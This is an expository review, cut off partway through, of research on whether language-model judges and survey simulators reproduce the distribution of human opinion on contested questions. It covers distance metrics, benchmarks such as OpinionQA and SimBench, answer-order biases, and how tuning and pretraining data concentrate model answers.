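# Whether language-model judges reproduce the spread of human opinion on contested questions

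## Human disagreement, model judges and how their spread is compared

A language-model judge is a language model that labels an item, or picks the better of two answers, in place of a person. When people agree on the label, researchers can test a judge by counting how often it matches them. Contested questions need a different test because substantial shares of informed, attentive people give different answers. The human answer to such a question is an opinion distribution, meaning the share of a stated population that gives each possible answer, and a judge that returns one confident verdict records only part of that distribution.

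In one example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, a user asks which concepts the chatbot would build into a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government. One response refuses, while the other calls the question fascinating and engages with it. The four people who compared them split over which was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model judge on pairs like this, where people disagreed and only one response complied. The judge picked the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and declared a tie 13% of the time. Across all of MultiPref, it named a winner about as often when people diverged (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, a second preference dataset, it named a winner somewhat less often when people diverged (57.3% against 64.6%), but that difference disappeared on pairs where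 annotators held strong opposite preferences.

### What preference labels are for

The verdict on such a pair is called a preference label and is used mainly in training. Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The base model can continue a document in many voices but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on examples of requests with suitable replies, a stage called instruction tuning. Next, people, or judges standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Developers also train many recent models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, mainly in mathematics and code.

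The usual tool for training on preferences is a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number r for its quality. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards mean an even split, a gap of 0.4 means roughly 60/40, and a gap of 3 means roughly 95/5. The formula can therefore represent a divided public, but the data often doesn't record the division. A soft label stores the shares, such as 60/40, while a hard label stores only the winner. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets hold either a single annotator's label or a single consensus label for each pair.

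Rankings by models also have uses outside training. OpenAI had participants rank model responses to prompts on which ideal behavior might be subjective, then compared their rankings with those of a model that ranks by the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI used the largest differences as the starting point for proposed changes to the Spec.

### Why people disagree

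The annotators of the video-game pair probably differed in their values, specifically in how much they thought a remote risk of harm should count against an innocent wish to design a game. Differences in taste can have a similar effect. When another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, people disagreed about whether a 356-word reply or a 53-word reply was better. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls this source of disagreement subjectivity, meaning that the label depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs.

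People can disagree about ambiguous items even when they share the same values. For example, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response is a first-person description of a robust database server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request, and the user could have settled which was right with one more sentence. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of the disagreements they examined to underspecified prompts like this one.

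Careless answers come from misclicks, misread instructions and tired annotators. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies disagreement from momentary inattention or fatigue as random, as opposed to systematic disagreement, which has stable causes. Only careless answers are noise, because they carry no information about the item or the person's opinion. A split over values shows what a population thinks, and one over an ambiguous item shows that the item has more than one reading.

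Consistent patterns in how annotators disagree are a better reason to take their disagreement seriously than the common argument that it persists as researchers collect more ratings. In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed with each other, others consistently diverged, and individual annotators had stable tendencies of their own, which random clicking could not produce. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists with more ratings. That alone is weak evidence, because random clicking at a steady rate would also produce persistent disagreement.

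It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement in preference data comes from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of response pairs that had divided annotators and assigned causes by hand, often several to one pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and errors in 14% and 24%. Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error. However, the error category covers hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which one annotator may overlook and another may notice and forgive, so it mixes inattention with judgment. The coders reached only moderate agreement on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) just under 0.6 in both datasets. The sources of disagreement also interact. In the taxonomy of *Beyond Consensus* (2026), linguistic ambiguity can lead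 members of different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways.

Careless annotation biases the comparison with judges in one direction, because random clicks push the human shares toward an even split. If 10% of annotators click at random among three answers, an item on which everyone else agrees comes out at about 93/3/3. The panel then looks more divided than its members are, and a judge measured against it looks more concentrated than it should. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, guard against this by keeping only items with more than three annotations. For their set of highly divided items, they also require at least two dissenters from the majority, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake.

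Researchers differ on what to do about the disagreement that remains. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity, which is better instructions or a refined labeling scheme. Xu and colleagues hold that genuine variation "cannot and should not be eliminated." *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position, in which researchers first work out where a task lies between noise and signal and then decide how to treat its disagreement. Much of the dispute is about what the labels are for. A company that wants one refusal policy can write a rule and train annotators to apply it, and the labels then measure compliance with the rule. If the aim is to learn what people think of a refusal, the same rule removes the differences of opinion that the labels were meant to record. Only for this second aim is there reason to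 want a model judge to reproduce the human spread.

### Distance, spread and order

Suppose a question has three answers and people choose A, B and C in the proportions 55/30/15. The most common way to compare a model's distribution with theirs is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. If 55% of people choose A and the other two options get 30% and 15%, a judge that always picks A is at distance ½(0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45.

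With only two answers, the measure is the gap between two percentages. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied this form to 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online advice forum, asking each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones. GPT models differed from the human shares by 0.25 on average and by about 0.34 on the most evenly divided dilemmas, where even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable." A judge that always gave the same verdict would differ by 0.5 on an exactly even split, so these models showed some spread, but far too little to match the human verdicts.

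Entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures only how spread out the answers are. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of possible answers gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when all answers are equally popular. The 55/30/15 panel has a normalized entropy of 0.89. A model that answered 15/30/55 would have the same entropy but differ from the panel by 0.40 in total variation, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer got which share.

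*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on 14 choices between two patients who need the same kidney. People gave the less popular answer in 17.3% of responses. Eight models each answered the full set 60 times and gave their own less frequent answer in 0.2% to 6.2% of responses, depending on the model. The models' answers varied less than people's, but they did not always match the majority's. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, while most people favored those with more.

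Total variation treats all answers as equally far apart, which is misleading when they form a scale. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, describe a survey question that everyone answers with "a great deal." A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1, although the first is clearly nearer. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving someone from the first answer to the third counts twice as much as moving them to the second. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals, added up from the first answer. If A, B and C are ordered, the running totals for people are 0.55 and 0.85, and those for the always-A judge are 1 and 1, so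 the distance is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. An always-C judge is at 1.40. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by the number of answers minus one and subtract the result from 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. They compare refusals separately because refusals have no place on the scale.

Ni and colleagues use variance correlation to measure whether a model's uncertainty rises where people's does. For a yes-or-no label that a share p of people apply, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at an even split. They compute this variance for people and for the model on every item, then correlate the two sets of values. A high correlation means the model can flag items likely to divide people, which helps in deciding which items need human review.

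The correlation between human and model variances needs a distance measure beside it. If 20% of people apply a label and the model predicts 80%, the variances are equal even though the majority opinions are opposite. A distance measure alone can miss which items are more divisive. Suppose the true shares on two items are 33% and 40%. Predictions of 40% and 33% have a smaller average error (0.07) than predictions of 15% and 40% (0.09), but only the second pair correctly identifies the more divisive item. The correlation is undefined for a judge with the same certainty on every item, because its variance is constant.

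Variance correlation also helps show how much disagreement is noise, because random clicks cannot be predicted from an item's text. A small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels reached a correlation of 0.55 on hate speech but only 0.02 on the chat preferences in HelpSteer2, where the best prompted language models reached about 0.23. The disagreement in HelpSteer2 is therefore either noisier or harder to predict from the text. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a related result using a simpler measure of agreement. Models that were given "hard to say" as an available answer were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less. Each question had only three annotators, so the measure is coarse.

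None of these measures treats a model's confidence in the majority answer as an estimate of how people split. Ni and colleagues describe a question on which people divide 60/40. A model that is 100% confident about which answer has the majority is correct and perfectly calibrated on that question, but reading its 100% as a forecast of human opinion would leave out the 40% who chose the other answer.

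### A score against guessing

A raw distance is hard to interpret without a benchmark for a poor answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a collection of 20 datasets of human survey answers, choices and judgments, use a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. With P for people, Q for the model and U for the uniform guess, their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

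A perfect match with the human shares scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything further from the human shares than the uniform guess scores below 0. The best of the 45 models tested averaged 40.8. For the 55/30/15 question, the uniform guess is at distance 0.217 from the human shares. The table adds a model that writes out its estimate of those shares as 65/25/10. Asking for a written estimate is one of several ways to get a distribution from a model.

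| Answer | Shares A/B/C | Total variation from people | Normalized entropy | Wasserstein, if ordered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 55/30/15 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 100 |
| Judge that always picks A | 100/0/0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 | −108 |
| Uniform guess | 33/33/33 | 0.217 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Stated distribution | 65/25/10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 54 |

The judge gets the majority answer right but still scores worse than guessing, because the score measures how well each describes the population's opinions. The judge is the better choice for someone who needs only the majority answer, since the guess doesn't favor any answer.

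On a two-answer question, a judge that always gives the majority answer is closer to the distribution of human opinion than a uniform guess only when the majority exceeds 75%. The judge's distance from that distribution is one minus the majority's share, and the uniform guess's distance is the majority's share minus one half. With three answers, of which only the leading one draws more than a third, the threshold is two thirds.

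*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the same two baselines for opinion surveys and book ratings. The average distance is 0.363 for the uniform guess and 0.712 for a distribution with all its weight on the most popular answer. The order matches the worked example, but the second figure looks too large. It implies that the top answer drew only 29% on average, and on a four-answer question with a split that flat, the uniform guess could be at most about 0.11 from the human distribution, well below the reported 0.363. If the second figure was calculated without the factor of one half, the correct value would be 0.356, and the two baselines would be about equal.

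The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. Near an even split, small errors can produce extreme scores. If people divide 34/33/33, a model that gives 40/30/30 is only 0.06 away but scores −800. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between people and the uniform guess over the whole dataset. This keeps the ranking of models on any one question but changes which distance scores 0. In a dataset where that average is 0.35, the always-A judge would score −29 on the example question, the stated distribution 71 and the uniform guess 38. The uniform guess is guaranteed to score 0 only over the dataset as a whole, so a positive score on a single question does not show that a model beat guessing there.

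### The human reference is a sample

The 55/30/15 split in the example describes a whole population, but researchers only see a sample of its members. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore treat the human shares as an empirical target, not as the error-free distribution. With m independent labels, the expected squared error of the observed shares is (1 − Σpᵢ²)/m, where the pᵢ are the true shares. For the example question, this is 0.117 with five labels and 0.006 with a hundred.

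A sample of 30 people would typically be about 0.10 from the true shares in total variation, as far away as the model that stated 65/25/10. Meister and colleagues found an error of similar size on real questions, where 30 draws from the human distribution were on average 0.115 from it. On average, sampling error in the reference can only increase the measured distance between a model and people, so small panels make good models look worse than they are. Small panels affect other statistics too. Li and colleagues used one measure of diversity to estimate how many independent people their 32 judges were worth, and for one task the estimate was 3.35 with five human labels per item and 4.24 with all hundred.

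Preference datasets have relatively few annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five and MultiPref has four. If a population is split 60/40, five randomly chosen members will produce the wrong majority 32% of the time and agree unanimously 9% of the time. A hard label made from such a panel can misidentify the majority view as well as omit the minority view.

Collecting more labels does not help if the annotators do not match the population whose labels the researcher wants. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists this as a separate problem, which it calls identity. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, with a defined target population and quotas for its subgroups. They cite an analysis which found that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. "Human preference" means the preferences of 189 people recruited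 on Prolific in MultiPref, and of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States in HelpSteer2.

Public opinion surveys do better on this point. Santurkar and colleagues build their human distributions from Pew Research polls of the U.S. public, weighting respondents to correct for over- and under-sampled groups. Hu and colleagues name the relevant population in every prompt, whether a national public or U.S. workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, but only eight of their 20 datasets use representative samples. They test narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, only on five large surveys, and leave out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 because the samples become too small.

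The description should also say when the human judgments were made. The forum verdicts that Russo and colleagues used come from posts made between July and December 2024, and they record the views of people who chose to comment at the time. OpenAI gives a similar warning about CoVal, its set of crowd-written criteria for scoring model answers: different prompts, populations and ways of aggregating opinions produce different criteria and scores.

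## What models answer when survey questions are put to them directly

The most direct way to look for human-like spread in a model is to give it a survey question with lettered options and measure the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token, or piece of text. Researchers rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 and treat the result as the model's opinion distribution. If a model puts 0.45 on A, 0.30 on B, 0.05 on C and the remaining 0.20 on other text, its distribution is 56% A, 38% B and 6% C.

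### Whose answers the early models matched

Santurkar and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The polls cover subjects such as guns, privacy and health, and provide human answers for the U.S. public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

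Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public in its opinions than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, while the OpenAI models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers poorly.

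The move toward liberals was only relative, since the match worsened for both groups but fell less for liberals. On the scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 against liberals and 0.773 against conservatives. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned on human feedback, scored 0.721 and 0.683.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic chat model. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. To their surprise, the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect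 on which countries' responses its answers resembled.

In both studies, the models concentrated their probability heavily on one answer. On most OpinionQA questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. To check whether it was reproducing some group's most popular answer, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's distribution toward its leading answer. They found that text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. A researcher who looked only at majority answers would have called it highly representative of Democrats. The Anthropic model showed similar concentration on a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy. It put 1.35% of its probability on the economy, which 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose. On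 that question, its total variation distance from the answers of Americans, one of the populations it matched best overall, was at least 0.40.

Telling models which group to answer for brought most of them only modestly closer to that group's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues steered each model toward 22 groups on 500 highly contentious questions in three ways: with an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, with a short biographical statement, or with an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever prompt worked best, which favors the models. Most models improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst remained the worst matched.

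When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a named country would answer, its answers moved toward that country's. For example, by default the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 67.3% to "depends on the situation." When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable." Among Russians surveyed, about 31% chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable." The prompt changed which answer dominated, but the model's answers remained far less divided than Russians' answers. Translating the questions into Russian had even less effect, and the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

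### Answers that follow the layout of the options

These comparisons assume that a model's probabilities reflect the content of the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested that assumption by putting 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Census questions suit this test because the spread of people's answers varies greatly from question to question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The entropy (a measure of spread) of a base model's answers hardly changed from one question to the next and depended mainly on the model's size.

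The cause was the order and labeling of the options. In the paper's illustration, a model gets the question about giving birth in the past year with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. It assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B, which rescales to 88% "yes." With the options swapped, it assigns 0.80 to A ("no") and 0.15 to B ("yes"), and the "yes" share falls to 16%. The average over the two orders is 52%. None of these figures is close to the census figure, and the model's preference for the letter A produces nearly all the difference between 88% and 16%.

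Every model tested had a substantial preference for certain answer letters, and models of a few billion parameters or fewer often chose the same letter for almost every question. People also favor options near the top of a written list, but the models favored the letter A even when it appeared lower down.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for these habits by averaging each model's answers over the possible orders of the answer choices. The base models' answers were then close to an even split on every question. Models with further training on instructions or preferences varied more between questions, but their answers were generally still more spread out than the census answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only six of the 25 questions.

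Apparent spread can therefore be as misleading as apparent opinion. A model that always picks A shows no spread in any one order of the answer options and maximum spread when its answers are averaged over all orders, although it behaves the same way in both cases. A judge that always preferred the first of two responses would likewise split 50/50 across both orders, whatever the responses contained.

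Evenly spread model answers also distort the ranking of which groups models represent best. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly over four ordered options. If one group answers 30/25/25/20 and another 70/20/7/3, the measure used in OpinionQA gives the model a score of 0.95 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. The model has no information about either group, yet it seems to represent the first one well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reran the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and found that models appeared to match a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. Moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with low incomes, whom the base models had seemed to represent best, gave the most even answers in their respective categories. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least even answers.

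This explains the group rankings more simply than the make-up of the training data does, and it probably also explains much of the country ranking. Three large tuned Llama models were exceptions, but they fit the pattern once the researchers averaged over the option orders. The objection is weaker against the finding of concentration. Flat answers cannot produce a 99% approval rating, and a preference for one letter is an unlikely cause because Santurkar and colleagues obtained similar results when they changed the prompt and shuffled the options.

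The problem persists with newer models and other ways of obtaining a distribution. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct write out percentages for World Values Survey questions and ranked 66 countries and regions by how well the percentages fit people's answers there. Mongolia came second. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be nearly uniform. Across three models, the written percentages were somewhat flatter than human answers, with average entropies of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.766 for humans. The same models' token probabilities were far more concentrated, with average entropies of 0.17 to 0.51.

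A match can also depend on the exact wording of a question. Survey researchers have found that people's answers shift when a question begins "Wouldn't you agree," when "forbid" replaces "not allow," or when the options appear in reverse. Adding a "don't know" or a middle option also changes the answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, made these five kinds of change to Pew questions and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models. They also introduced typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. The full set had 2,578 pairs of questions.

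No model shifted in the human direction on all five kinds of change, and every model shifted significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. Llama 2 70B, a base model, came closest to human behavior. The Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had tuned on human feedback, reacted less than their base versions to the rewordings that sway people and more to the errors that people ignore, with the larger shift in 21 of the 27 cases where both versions shifted. Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of the human effects from earlier studies without putting the altered questions to people, so they could not compare the sizes of the shifts in models and people.

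GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had nearly identical scores for matching the U.S. public on OpinionQA but reacted very differently when the questions were changed. A good score on the earlier benchmarks therefore shows that a model matched people on one version of the questions, but it is weak evidence that the model would still match them if a question contained a misspelling.

### Scores against a uniform guess

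In SimBench, from Hu and colleagues, a model cannot earn a good overall score just by spreading its answers evenly across the options. The benchmark includes opinion polls, but people in its datasets also chose between gambles, described their own personalities, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated jokes and answered general-knowledge questions. One part has 7,167 test questions about broad populations, and another has 6,343 about narrower groups. The participants came from more than 130 countries.

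Hu and colleagues used token probabilities only for base models. They told tuned models to imagine being a group of people with a shared description and to estimate what percentage would choose each option. SimBench therefore measures how well tuned models forecast people's answers, which is a different ability from giving answers that vary as people's do.

| Model | Type | SimBench score | Average total variation distance |
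|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | tuned | 40.80 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4.1 | tuned | 34.55 | 0.209 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | tuned | 34.52 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | tuned | 28.40 | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | tuned | 16.56 | 0.263 |
| OLMo 2 32B | base | 15.90 | 0.283 |
| Uniform guess | none | 0 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | tuned | −0.15 | 0.317 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | tuned | −21.36 | 0.404 |

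The score and the raw distance can disagree slightly, as they do for Llama 3.1 8B, because an error lowers the score more in datasets where people are close to evenly divided. Of the 45 models, ten scored below zero and most scored under 20. The score compares the model and the uniform guess with people but not with each other, so it doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' claim that even the best model's predictions were closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. A score of about 41 means that the model removed roughly two fifths of the uniform guess's error.

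Scores improved roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of parameters by about the same factor. The tuned Llama models in the table follow this pattern, but the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 did not differ significantly. Tuning usually helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters and often hurt smaller ones.

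More reasoning before answering made almost no difference to scores. A higher reasoning setting raised o4-mini's score from 27.77 to 28.99, but a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.80 to 39.46. Instructions to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and barely changed DeepSeek-V3's. Hu and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning leads models to predict more deliberate choices than people make. Four comparisons among models from 2025 are too few to establish this, or to show how models trained to reason at greater length would score.

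Performance depended heavily on the kind of question. The five best models did well on stated opinions and self-descriptions, with scores of up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On jokes, conspiracy beliefs and a questionnaire about manipulating others, they often did worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training keeps models from simulating unusual or disapproved views. This may explain the poor results on conspiracy beliefs and manipulation, but it is unlikely to explain those on jokes.

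The five best models tested with group-specific prompts scored between 1.27 and 4.61 points lower on them than on prompts about whole populations. The average loss was 9.91 points for groups defined by religiosity and 4.97 for political groups, but only 1.24 for men and women. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably near the upper end of what other questions would show.

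### Where people agree and where they divide

Tuning can lower a model's score on the questions that divide people most, which the average score doesn't show. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and above an entropy of about 0.8 it became a loss. On a question with two answers, that entropy corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so the loss occurs where people are split more evenly than that. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to training that rewards a model for finding a single best answer.

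Some of this pattern would appear even if base models could not predict opinion at all, because a uniform guess scores above zero on the most divided questions in a dataset. Base models that spread their answers almost evenly across the options, like those in the census study, would get the same advantage. The best SimBench base model scored 15.90 overall, so these models were not merely guessing, but their lead on divided questions probably overstates how well they predict opinion.

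To separate the benefits of tuning from the harm, Hu and colleagues ran a causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that works through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's prediction. One regression estimates how much tuning changes that entropy, and a second estimates how the score depends on tuning and entropy together. Both control for how divided people were, for the model family and for the dataset. The results fit together as follows:

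- Tuning lowered the normalized entropy of predictions by 0.11.
- With tuning held constant, each full unit of entropy was worth 15.60 points.
- The product of the two is the indirect effect of tuning, a loss of 1.74 points before rounding.
- With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points, the direct effect.
- The total effect was 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72 points.

Hu and colleagues interpret the direct effect as better instruction-following and the indirect effect as the loss from concentrating predictions on fewer answers. Separating the two requires the strong assumption that extra entropy adds the same number of points on every question. On a question where 95% of people agree, a flatter prediction should lose points.

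The comparison also changes the method of measurement, because the base models' distributions came from token probabilities and the tuned models' from written estimates. When Hu and colleagues took token probabilities from tuned models as well, the scores were much lower and in many cases far below zero. The gain of 4.72 points is therefore the combined effect of tuning a model and asking it for a forecast, and the loss of 1.74 points reflects only concentration in the forecasts. Concentration in the tuned models' own answers probably lowers scores much more.

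They also scored Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on the results of psychology experiments. The base model scored 1.21, Centaur 8.54 and the ordinary tuned version 16.56. Like the base models, Centaur did better as people became more divided, so further training need not make a model worse on divided questions.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separated the effects of tuning and method by using both methods on both kinds of model. They took 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey and tested three pairs of base and tuned models. In one test, each model answered in its own words, as an interviewee would, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. This test used no lettered options, so a preference for the letter A could not affect the replies. In the other, each model directly estimated what percentage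 of people chose each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers, for the public as a whole and six groups. A uniform guess had a distance of 0.271.

| Models | Base, own answers | Tuned, own answers | Base, estimate | Tuned, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

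Tuning made the models' own answers much worse in every pair, even though the researchers raised the tuned models' randomness setting to encourage variety. Tuning improved the models' estimates in two of the three pairs. A judge that picks the better of two responses gives its own answer, so the first two columns are more relevant to it than a SimBench score.

Two results suggest that the base models' own answers were not merely flat, even though they were hardly better than a uniform guess on total variation. On the Wasserstein distance, under which near misses count as smaller errors, the base models averaged 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for the guess. They also reproduced much of the human pattern in which groups differ most from each other, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, though the differences were only about 70% of their human size. Flat answers would have shown no differences between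 groups. The tuned models reproduced the pattern less well and made the differences about twice their human size.

### Models released in 2026

The newest models in SimBench date from the first half of 2025, and later results suggest that forecasts have improved. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on estimates, had an average distance of 0.142 from people's answers, about half that of the uniform guess. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 reached average distances of 0.062 and 0.061 on 400 comparisons from European opinion surveys, but their prompts included examples of human data. This progress is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that, across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and much less with scores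 in competition mathematics (0.48).

The newer models' simulated answers have not improved in the same way. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used models to simulate the participants in 15 social science studies and compared the results with the human data. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distorted the distribution of human responses more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller and weaker model. The normalized error ranged from 0.125 for Qwen to 0.164 for the worst of the three. In one study, each of the three stronger models simulated a pair of experimental conditions in which participants' responses did not vary.

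The stronger models also made larger errors on the size of experimental effects, averaging 1.25 to 3.90 in Cohen's d, compared with 0.80 for Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Too little spread inflates it, which may explain part of this error. A version of Qwen that the researchers had adapted to human behavior reduced the error in the response distributions to 0.076.

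Giving a model descriptions of individual people does not reliably restore the variation in answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), between 97% and 100% of GPT-6 Sol's simulated Americans gave the same answer on three of five Pew questions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of 100 pairings of a persona with an OpinionQA question. Such repetition is less of a fault if the persona represents one person, who might also answer consistently, than if it represents a group. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites a test of AI respondents that Pew published in September 2026 under the title "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really."

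## Why training pulls a model toward one answer

A chat model is trained first to predict a large body of text, then to match a set of reference answers, and then to maximize a reward. None of these targets is the distribution of opinion in a population, and the later two usually push the model to concentrate its probability on fewer answers.

### Whose text a base model learns from

During pretraining, a model's penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a share p(i) of similar passages continue with token i, and the model gives that token probability q(i), the average penalty is −Σ p(i) log q(i). This is lowest when q equals p. If the text divides 55/45 between two continuations, the best prediction is also 55/45, so pretraining favors matching the spread of the text.

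The spread of text can differ greatly from the spread of opinion, because prolific writers count many times and people who write nothing about the question don't count. Suppose 20% of a population hold a view, and each of them writes five times as much about the question as each of the others. Their view would make up about 56% of the text but only 20% of the responses to a representative survey.

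*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes how developers repeatedly trained models on Wikipedia, collections of books and popular online articles. The people who wrote these sources are a fairly small and biased sample of the population, with too many from socially dominant positions. Preliminary analyses of one book collection, Books3, found mostly American and British authors, especially of romance, mystery and children's books. GPT-2's developers collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users decided which pages were worth including.

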